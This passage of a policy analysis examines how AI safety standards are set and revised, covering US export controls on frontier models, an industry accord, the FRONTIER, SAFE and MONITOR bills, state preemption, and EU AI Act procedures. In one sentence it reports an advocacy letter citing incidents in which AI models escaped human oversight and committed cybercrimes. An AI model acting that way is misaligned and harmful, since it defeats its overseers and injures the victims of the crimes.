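Section 553 doesn't apply "to the extent that" a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, and the agency doesn't have to publish a finding to use this exemption. There is a strong case that the exemption covers the NSA's test, since a military agency uses it to measure abilities that matter in cyber warfare. But courts don't treat everything connected to the armed forces as a military function. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption to Energy Department rules for civilian guards at a nuclear weapons test site. A challenger could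 argue that deciding when a private company may release a commercial product to hospitals and banks isn't a military function either. A court could accept that argument and still leave the test in place.

To decide whether the foreign affairs exemption applies, several courts have asked whether public rulemaking would have clearly undesirable international consequences. The government could argue that debating the threshold in public would reveal to China which abilities worry the NSA. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret, but a weaker one for keeping secret how a company asks for a review.

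An agency that skips public comment may still have to publish its policy. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish their general policies and interpretations in the Federal Register, and they can't use an unpublished one against someone who had no actual notice of it. The rule has exceptions for properly classified material. Companies at the August briefing had notice, but the rule could help a developer that wasn't briefed.

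### The export statute's own exemption

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its strongest defence against legal challenges, because it exempts functions under the Act from notice and comment and from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. An export control therefore can't fail because Commerce ignored a good objection, as an EPA rule can (*Ohio v. EPA*). Nobody has a right to make the objection, and a court can't apply the usual test of reasonableness.

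Litigation over computer files for 3D-printed guns shows how much difference this makes. In *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington invalidated a letter that had allowed people to publish the files online. The government then issued new rules moving control of the files to the Commerce Department. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), an appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing those rules.

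A challenger can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The second claim is very hard to win. When Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its placement on an export blacklist, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2022 that the company had to show Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. A debatable reading of the statute wasn't enough. Under that test, the argument that access isn't an export might fail even if most lawyers found it persuasive.

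A challenger may have a better argument under the section of the export law that Commerce cited. It allows controls on emerging technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security, and it requires a notice and comment period as part of identifying them. The general exemption doesn't obviously cancel that specific duty. Commerce could point out that in 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. A challenger would reply that the government could not have identified Fable 5 by asking about AI as a whole eight years earlier.

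The export law's exemption doesn't cover the voluntary framework, because the departments wrote it under an executive order that doesn't invoke that law. If a court found the framework binding, the departments would need one of the other exemptions.

### Secrecy, speed and consent

The government's case for secrecy is partly convincing. In its October letter, the government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and it derived its list of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Developers could also train their models on a published cyber test. The Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details must stay classified but argues against hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. That seems right for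 most of the framework. For example, the government could publish how it chooses trusted partners without naming them.

The need for speed is a better argument for the June letter than for the framework. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. If attackers could have used Fable 5 to break into hospitals that weekend, there would have been no time for a comment period. Several critics accept this. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council also wants a public process set by statute. New York's emergency rules can take effect the same day, but they still expire.

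Officials also stress that developers take part voluntarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Saif Khan, who advised that administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Their complaint is partly about favouritism. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over a military contract. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the June letter was a security decision or a continuation of that dispute, and an administration acting in good faith can't prove its motives.

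### The accord of 29 September

In late September the White House turned to self-regulation. Executives of six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both.

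On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA reports these milestones from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
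| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. They could use that month to let the auditors point out standards that would be impossible to check. The schedule also gives each company a chance to pick an auditor who likes its draft.

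The companies will write the standards, but it isn't clear whether they will do so separately or together. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company writes its own. Each could then presumably change its standards alone, as it can change its safety framework in California, but the accord has no known requirement to publish and justify the new version, as California does. But the signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which suggests a common minimum that the six would revise by agreement. Crowell & Moring mention no role for the public or any agency in approving the standards. The task force helped to set the dates and could press for changes at the next meeting, but it has no apparent power to order them.

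The accord is voluntary, and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. It could have legal effects sooner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance but had no auditor would risk FTC action. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four leaders. If a developer promised in its Californian safety framework to follow the latest version of the common standards, its competitors would have a say in its legal duties whenever those standards were revised.

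Antitrust law may limit how the six companies use their meetings. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. American courts let competitors write standards together partly because open and balanced procedures make it harder to use a standard against a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code, which many governments adopted as law. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court refused it immunity from antitrust law.

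The steel makers at least had to win a vote at a meeting their competitors could attend. The accord's signatories could reduce their legal risk by sending a draft to a body such as INCITS, where smaller developers could object and get a written answer, but they would probably not have a finished standard by 31 January.

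## Bills in Congress: competing answers on who sets and updates standards

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, but its members had written three detailed proposals. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

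FRONTIER, the oldest of the three bills, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that draft on 4 June and later split it into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They introduced FRONTIER on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Trahan has since been revising it, so far without Obernolte's formal support.

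Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will hold majorities there of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Which rules would need public comment

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires notice and comment for every regulation under the Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write nearly all of them.

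| Subject of the rules | First rules due | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for safety frameworks | 180 days after enactment | At least once a year |
| Licensing and oversight of private verifiers | 180 days after enactment | None set |
| Which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger disclosure | 180 days after enactment | None set |
| Higher thresholds for which developers the Act covers | No deadline | At least every two years |

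The 180-day deadline is very short. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, three sets of rules would be due on 28 August. The median federal rule on the frtracker.app tracker took 168 days from proposal to final version, which would leave 12 days to appoint the Under Secretary, draft the rules and get them through White House review. Agencies often miss deadlines like this. Courts don't usually accept a deadline alone as a reason to skip public comment, so the rules would most likely be late.

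The Under Secretary must review the framework requirements every year, which is about as often as the procedure allows. The review has to lead to changes only if the Under Secretary thinks they are "necessary or appropriate".

FRONTIER's disclosure rules would fill a gap in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to publicly justify any "material modification" of its framework but doesn't define the term. FRONTIER copies California's 30-day deadline for the justification but would have the Under Secretary decide, after public comment, which changes count. Its ban on misleading statements is weaker than California's, which covers statements about catastrophic risk in general. FRONTIER's ban covers only the reports that developers publish with new models, so a developer that gave a misleading reason for weakening its framework might not violate it.

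### Tests inside a verifier's plan

FRONTIER requires two kinds of outside check, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

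The bill defines adequate safeguards as ones that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it gives no test or number for judging this. Instead, each organisation applying for a licence must submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and can take advice from expert panels.

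The public would have no right to comment on these plans, though it could comment on the licensing regulations, which set the procedure for submitting them. Approving a plan is a licensing decision about one applicant. Federal law treats licensing separately from rulemaking, and the bill adds no comment period of its own. The bill also doesn't require anyone to publish the plans. It exempts verifiers' reports on developers from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption doesn't clearly cover the plans, but a verifier could ask the government to withhold parts of its plan as trade secrets.

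Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law. It argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke the licences of those that perform poorly. The bill requires revocation in some cases, including when technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier that kept using Cybench after every new model had solved it would therefore risk losing its licence.

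Competition could also weaken standards. Developers choose their verifiers, so a verifier with a demanding plan may lose customers to one with an easier plan. The Under Secretary would have to prevent this by rejecting weak plans, without hearing from outsiders who might spot the weaknesses.

### One cyber test, two routes

Suppose that on 8 January 2029, almost two years after the Act takes effect, everyone learns that the leading models now solve every task in the standard cyber test. Both a federal regulation and a licensed verifier's plan specify that test. The Under Secretary starts drafting a replacement that day. The verifier's approved plan lets it replace any saturated test, so it switches tests immediately and finds after two weeks that a developer's safeguards are weaker than it had thought.

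The regulation's dates in the table below are estimates based on a month of drafting, a typical White House review and the tracker's median time from proposal to final rule. The verifier's dates from 29 January onwards are the latest the bill allows if the verifier made its last regular report on 15 December.

| Date in 2029 | Changing the regulation | Changing the verifier's test |
|---|---|---|
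| 8 January | Drafting begins | The verifier switches tests |
| 22 January | | The verifier withdraws its earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate |
| 29 January | | It reports this to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 5 February | | The developer tells the verifier what it will do |
| 12 February | | The verifier gives its opinion of that response |
| 19 February | | The developer sends both documents to the Under Secretary |
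| 30 April | The Under Secretary publishes the proposal and invites comments | |
| 15 July | | The developer publishes the verifier's next regular report |
| 15 October | The Under Secretary issues the final rule | |
| 14 November | The rule takes effect | |

The verifier's route is about ten months faster, and the government has the developer's response six weeks after the switch. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the special report of 29 January. The public might first hear about the new test from the regular report in July, when the verifier would have been using it for half a year, and the developer could redact details to protect cybersecurity.

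That seems acceptable for choosing the exercises, but much less so for setting the pass mark, which determines how much risk the public bears. Under FRONTIER, a private company would set the pass mark in a document that the public may never see.

The bill already lets the Under Secretary separate the two decisions through the licensing regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments. The regulations could let verifiers change tests freely but require them to publish a proposed pass mark and take comments on it. The bill doesn't settle whether a verifier needs approval to change its plan, but the regulations could require approval for every change. Without such a rule, a verifier that departed from its plan to use a better test would probably keep its licence, because the Under Secretary must revoke a licence only if the departure materially impairs the verifier's work.

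### Guidance that would have legal effects

Two other parts of the bill would give legal weight to documents that need no comment period.

One concerns lawsuits against verifiers. The June draft already included a liability shield for them, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the July bill, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury that it had caused through wilful misconduct. A verifier that met its duties under the Act and followed "all applicable regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" from the Under Secretary would be immune even from those suits. A new guideline from the Under Secretary could therefore change what a verifier must do to be certain of immunity, and a cautious verifier would treat it as binding.

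The other concerns emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that violated the suspension order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary must apply any methods that the department has published for judging such risks. The Secretary must tell Congress twice a year about changes to these methods, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to invite comments on them. Notice and comment are required for regulations, and the Secretary could argue that a published testing method isn't a regulation.

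There are good reasons to let the Secretary update emergency methods quickly, but the bill's other checks protect the developer. A provisional order, which the Secretary can issue before any formal finding, lapses after 45 days at most. The developer can get a hearing within that time and can challenge a final order in court. A security researcher who thought the methods missed a serious danger could formally object only by petitioning for a new rule.

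### Would FRONTIER set binding safety standards?

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills, "with no binding federal safety standards". This description is only partly right for the July version.

The July bill orders the Under Secretary to issue "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. If one of them required every framework to include cyber testing before release, most people would call it a binding federal standard, because a large developer would have to include the testing and the bill would penalise the developer for not doing what its framework promised.

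The bill has a drafting flaw, though. The section that requires developers to have a framework lists what it must contain, but the list omits the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The penalty of up to $1 million a day is for violating that section. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, so the sponsors clearly meant them to bind. A developer could still argue that it had done everything on the list, and that Congress has to be clear when it imposes penalties. Adding a line to the list that requires frameworks to meet the minimum requirements would fix this.

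Hashim and colleagues are more convincing about the models themselves. The bill doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model that its verifier considers inadequately protected. The developer must describe how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the Under Secretary receives the verifier's opinion of that response. But the penalties are for failing to report or cooperate, so unless the danger is imminent, the developer could apparently report an inadequate response and release the model anyway. The Under Secretary might be able to prevent this, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase may refer only to what verifiers must do.

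Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November, but the full text was not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the revision keeps the July provisions on minimum requirements, it too has binding standards for frameworks but not for models. If Trahan has dropped them, the Transformer description is correct, and developers would write the operative text, much as they do in California.

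### Thresholds that can only rise

FRONTIER uses the same computing threshold as California, 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold, and the revenue and spending thresholds, by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

The instructions for setting the thresholds can conflict with this limit. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose that in 2029 a developer can train a model as dangerous as today's best with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computation needed today. Following the instructions would mean lowering the threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to do that and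 could only publish a finding that no increase was justified.

Letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it has a sensible purpose. An agency that can lower a threshold can extend its own authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and those companies may be too small to object effectively. Raising a threshold only releases companies from regulation. The agency must also wait at least 180 days before an increase takes effect, which gives critics time to go to court.

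But the bill already protects small companies by requiring a framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A lower computing threshold therefore wouldn't impose a framework on a start-up, though the start-up would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold but keep the financial thresholds fixed, which would address most of the worry about overreach.

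The one-way threshold is more troubling when combined with the bill's July clause on state law. That clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It covers anyone who builds an AI model, however small. A developer whose model fell below the federal threshold would have no federal duties under the Act, and states couldn't impose new ones in these areas. Each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more developers would be in that position.

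### Government evaluators or a licence for each model

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Beyer saying the sponsors were still seeking input "from experts and safety leaders". They released a discussion draft by early December. Because Maloy is a Republican, SAFE is the only one of the three bills that currently has support from both parties.

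According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and government evaluators embedded in the companies would test them before any internal or external use. Developers therefore couldn't choose a lenient verifier. The government would also learn quickly when a test had stopped working, since its own staff would be running it. But it would normally need to go through notice and comment to replace a binding standard, unless Congress exempted it.

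The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models. If CAISI agreed on these limits with each company separately, it could probably revise them the same way, without public comment. The limits might matter more than any cyber test, because CAISI could in effect use them to ban fully automated AI research.

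SAFE would also start slowly. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, or on 1 September 2028 if it were enacted on 1 March 2027. An agency could use that time to write its first standards properly, which FRONTIER's 180 days hardly allow. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months a very long wait given how fast AI is developing. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of one release every seven weeks, one company could release 11 more models in that time.

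Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal reviews of new models into a licensing system. Private verifiers would assess the models, and a developer would need approval before release. A licensing office has more influence over developers than an ordinary regulator because it can apply new criteria to the next application. The public can comment on those criteria if they are in regulations, but if they are in guidance, a developer with a finished model waiting for approval is unlikely to challenge in court whether the guidance is binding.

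### What the developers propose

AI developers have asked Congress for federal rules too, but they disagree about how much an agency should be able to change.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on what appears to be the blueprint OpenAI published in June. It describes a checkpoint before release that depends on CAISI. The institute warns that this requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. A shortage of evaluators could therefore relax the rule without any change in its text. The institute also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine and the government might do the work faster and more independently.

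The same comments point out that the blueprint supports liability for severe harms but states this as a single principle. If Congress enacted it that way, courts would have to decide after a disaster what a careful developer should have done. Their decisions would become the standard, and developers would learn of changes to it from later judgments.

Anthropic had asked Congress for a transparency law with minimum standards for safety frameworks. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers. It disappointed many who had expected Anthropic to support strong regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, evaluators would need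 no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found that rulemaking was "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. If no agency can revise the requirements, Congress must pass a new statute whenever they become outdated. Until it does, the companies and the evaluators they hire would decide what the outdated wording means in practice.

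Bullock also conceded that limiting executive power might be sensible. The Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models in June supports that view, and the company could reasonably want a judge involved before another shutdown. But Congress can restrain emergency orders without giving up rulemaking. FRONTIER would make its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would use ordinary notice and comment for the permanent rules, which are the part that has to keep up with new tests.

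According to The Next Web, Anthropic replied to its critics that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording. The reply doesn't address the complaint about rulemaking.

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would give the government more power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the outline's main proposals, including risk assessments before training, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The outline also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

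A statute based on this outline would have to specify who sets the thresholds and who may change the 60-day waiting period. That period could become too short if models improved much faster, or needlessly long if evaluators learned to finish in a week. Congress could write the initial 60 days into the law and let an agency adjust the period within limits after public comment.

Representative Greg Casar rejected Amodei's plan as inadequate, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. This would leave the main decision to elected politicians, since a developer that wanted to build such a system would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

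### A floor that cannot fall

On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate about AI safety standards. Their letter asks that any federal law let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory and enforceable standards (ARI, 2026). It cites incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and argues that voluntary transparency is limited to what the companies allow.

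ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives a more detailed plan. Each developer would still write a safety framework, but it would have to meet federal minimum standards. A regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and the findings of government examiners. Developers could advise on the standards but not write them. Private verifiers might eventually help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but only the government could judge whether a framework was good enough.

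The standards could rise over time but, in ARI's words, "never fall below a level already set". ARI says this would stop companies from weakening their own commitments whenever they like. It would prevent changes like those Anthropic has repeatedly made to its threshold for automated AI research, and a developer could no longer revise a difficult requirement just as its models approached it.

Whether such a floor lets regulators remove obsolete measures depends on what it protects. ARI would allow a regulator to relax technical standards if advances in safety permit it, as long as the public is never exposed to "lower safety margins" than before. A regulator could therefore drop a content filter that every attacker had learned to bypass, because the filter no longer adds any safety. It could also replace a working filter with a cheaper one that worked equally well.

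A saturated test is harder to replace. If the floor were the hypothetical 90 per cent rule on Cybench and the regulator wanted to switch to ExploitBench, the new mark would have to be below 54 per cent, Mythos 5.1's score, to keep that model restricted. It would have to be lower still to cover weaker models that had also solved Cybench. The regulator would therefore be setting the new pass mark to reproduce the results of a test it had just declared uninformative.

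Some of those weaker models may turn out to be harmless, perhaps because software companies have fixed the flaws the models could exploit. ARI's plan can be read as letting the regulator lift restrictions on these models, since doing so wouldn't expose the public to more danger than before. But ARI also promises that developers will never be able to deploy systems with "previously prohibited behavior", which can be read as requiring the regulator to keep the restrictions even if the models no longer put anyone at risk.

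The floor would also keep some effective measures in place even though their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. If a safeguard slightly reduced a tiny risk but delayed medical research by a month, the law would forbid removing it because that would slightly lower the safety margin. A regulator might also hesitate to adopt a strict rule if it knew it could never undo it.

Federal law already has floors of this kind. One prohibits the Energy Department from weakening its efficiency standards for household appliances. In 2001 the department adopted a new standard for central air conditioners, and after a change of administration it tried to substitute a weaker one. A federal appeals court ruled in *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004) that it could not. The floor worked as Congress intended, but it was easy to apply because efficiency is a single number and the second standard was plainly lower. AI safety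 has no such measure, so if a regulator replaced one hacking test with another, both sides could produce experts on whether the safety margin had fallen. The dispute might keep the old test in force for years.

ARI's plan would be easier to apply if Congress defined the floor as a level of risk to the public and required the regulator to publish a comparison with that floor whenever it changed a standard. Outsiders could then challenge the comparison, though people would still disagree because estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain. The toy commission changed its assumptions and judged a higher noise limit to be as safe as the old one, and an AI regulator could do something similar with much less certain numbers.

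The plan is more flexible than its slogan suggests. The regulator would adjust the computing threshold as it became a worse guide to capability, and would later switch to a definition based on capabilities. The regulator could also add new categories of risk, but only Congress could remove the original five. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would give Congress a chance to remove obsolete rules, but the floor could disappear if members failed to agree.

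ARI wants a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard to be able to prompt the government to require it of everyone. A company might welcome this as a way to impose costs on rivals that had not yet built the safeguard. But a company that found the safeguard expensive might prefer not to demonstrate it publicly, because it could never take the demonstration back.

### State laws as another way to change the rules

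The bills also differ on *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. This affects how standards change because, without preemption, a state can act when Congress or a federal agency doesn't.

The July version of FRONTIER was meant to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it did, developers would follow one set of rules, and New York's new AI office would lose much of its power to write rules. But the clause meant to replace the state laws is badly worded. It bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new.

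Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier, broader June draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a December debate in which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and attributed the limit to FRONTIER. The July text of FRONTIER has no such limit, and its preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

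Trahan's November revision turns the clause into "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, while weaker ones would be preempted. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. California could then require a new cyber test while the federal agency was still reviewing comments.

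Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could change with each amendment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If a federal agency cut its own deadline from 96 hours to 48, the New York rule would become the weaker one and might lapse. It isn't clear whether it would revive if the agency later went back to 96. ARI has a neater solution. It would leave the state law in force and treat a developer as complying with it while the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If the federal rule became weaker than the state's, the state duty would apply again.

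Technology companies would prefer a single rulebook. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in the December debate that the aim should be "a harmonized national approach", and that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. That argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for most others, because their main duties fall on a few very large companies that already comply with several countries' rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would leave little to harmonise.

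### The White House's objection

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. It objected to creating a new rulemaking body and preferred to rely on existing agencies. All three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Their sponsors could describe it as either a new body or a new office in an existing agency. Trahan's office seems to have had this kind of objection in mind when it called the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

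The administration's position has been hard to reconcile with its actions since June, when it began to review models under criteria that it won't publish. The government has still set requirements for AI developers, but because the administration refused to create a rulemaking body, officials set them without a comment period. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to pass one of these bills over the President's objection. The Democrats' new majorities fall short of that, so they will need either Republican votes or a change of mind from the President.

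## The European Union: delegated acts, guidelines and the code of practice

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Congress is debating. Its AI Act imposes duties on all *providers*, the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly those powerful enough to do harm on a large scale, have additional, stricter duties. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests they must run or how much risk is acceptable.

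Those details are in documents that are easier to change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change some of the Act's numbers by *delegated act*, unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. Providers can sign a code of practice that explains in detail how to carry out their duties. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on these models, and the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, advises.

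### Moving the threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend this figure by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission decides whether a change is necessary, so the duty is less strict than "shall" suggests. It can raise or lower the figure, whereas the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could only raise the American one.

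The two examples can justify opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms reduce the computation a capable model needs, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies exceed 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. In a question-and-answer page from early 2025, the European Commission described the aim as continuing to "single out the most advanced models". Suppose that by 2028 the leading models take 10^27 operations to train and the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26. A model as good at hacking as today's best might then leave the stricter category because others had overtaken it, even though it was just as useful to an attacker. The Commission said it could add thresholds instead of moving the existing one, which might avoid this.

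The procedure is in Article 97. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Article 97 doesn't mention the public, but it refers to a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions in which the Commission also committed itself to public consultation. In practice the Commission normally puts a draft delegated act online for four weeks of feedback. If it had finished drafting by the end of January 2027 and needed a month to consider the comments, the rest could go like this:

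| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The Commission publishes the draft and invites feedback |
| 1 March | The feedback period ends |
| 1 April | The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| 1 July | The three months for objections end, and the act can enter into force |
| 1 October | The objection period ends if Parliament or the Council has extended it by three months |

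Without an extension, this takes 150 days from publication, slightly less than the 168-day median for recent American rules. It could be quicker, because the objection period ends early if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The main difference from American rulemaking is that EU law has no general duty to answer important comments. If a researcher showed that a higher threshold would exempt a dangerous group of models, the Commission could adopt the act without mentioning the point. An American agency that ignored such a comment would risk losing in court, as the EPA did over its pollution plan.

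Elected politicians have more power over delegated acts, however, than they have over rules in the American procedure. To reject a federal rule, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend the act, so if Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25 to the Commission's 10^26, it could only reject the whole act and hope for a better draft. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, according to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, although acts already in force would remain valid. Parliament and the Council receive drafts at the same time as the national experts, and their staff can attend the expert meetings, so they can usually get their objections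 resolved before a formal veto.

A member state can ask the EU's courts to annul a delegated act without showing that the act harms it. A company newly covered by a lower threshold could probably sue too, because the act would directly change its duties. The courts would almost certainly refuse to hear a safety group's challenge to a higher threshold, because the act would not directly change the group's legal position. The procedure therefore favours companies, unless a government is willing to bring the safety group's case.

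The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, the date of the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Parliament and the Council had just amended the AI Act in dozens of places through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but they did not change Article 51.

The Omnibus also suggests that amending the statute needn't take much longer than adopting a delegated act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later. They hurried because rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August. A change to the threshold might not get the same priority.

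### Covering one model at a time

The Commission can also place a single model in the stricter category without changing the threshold. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act, such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

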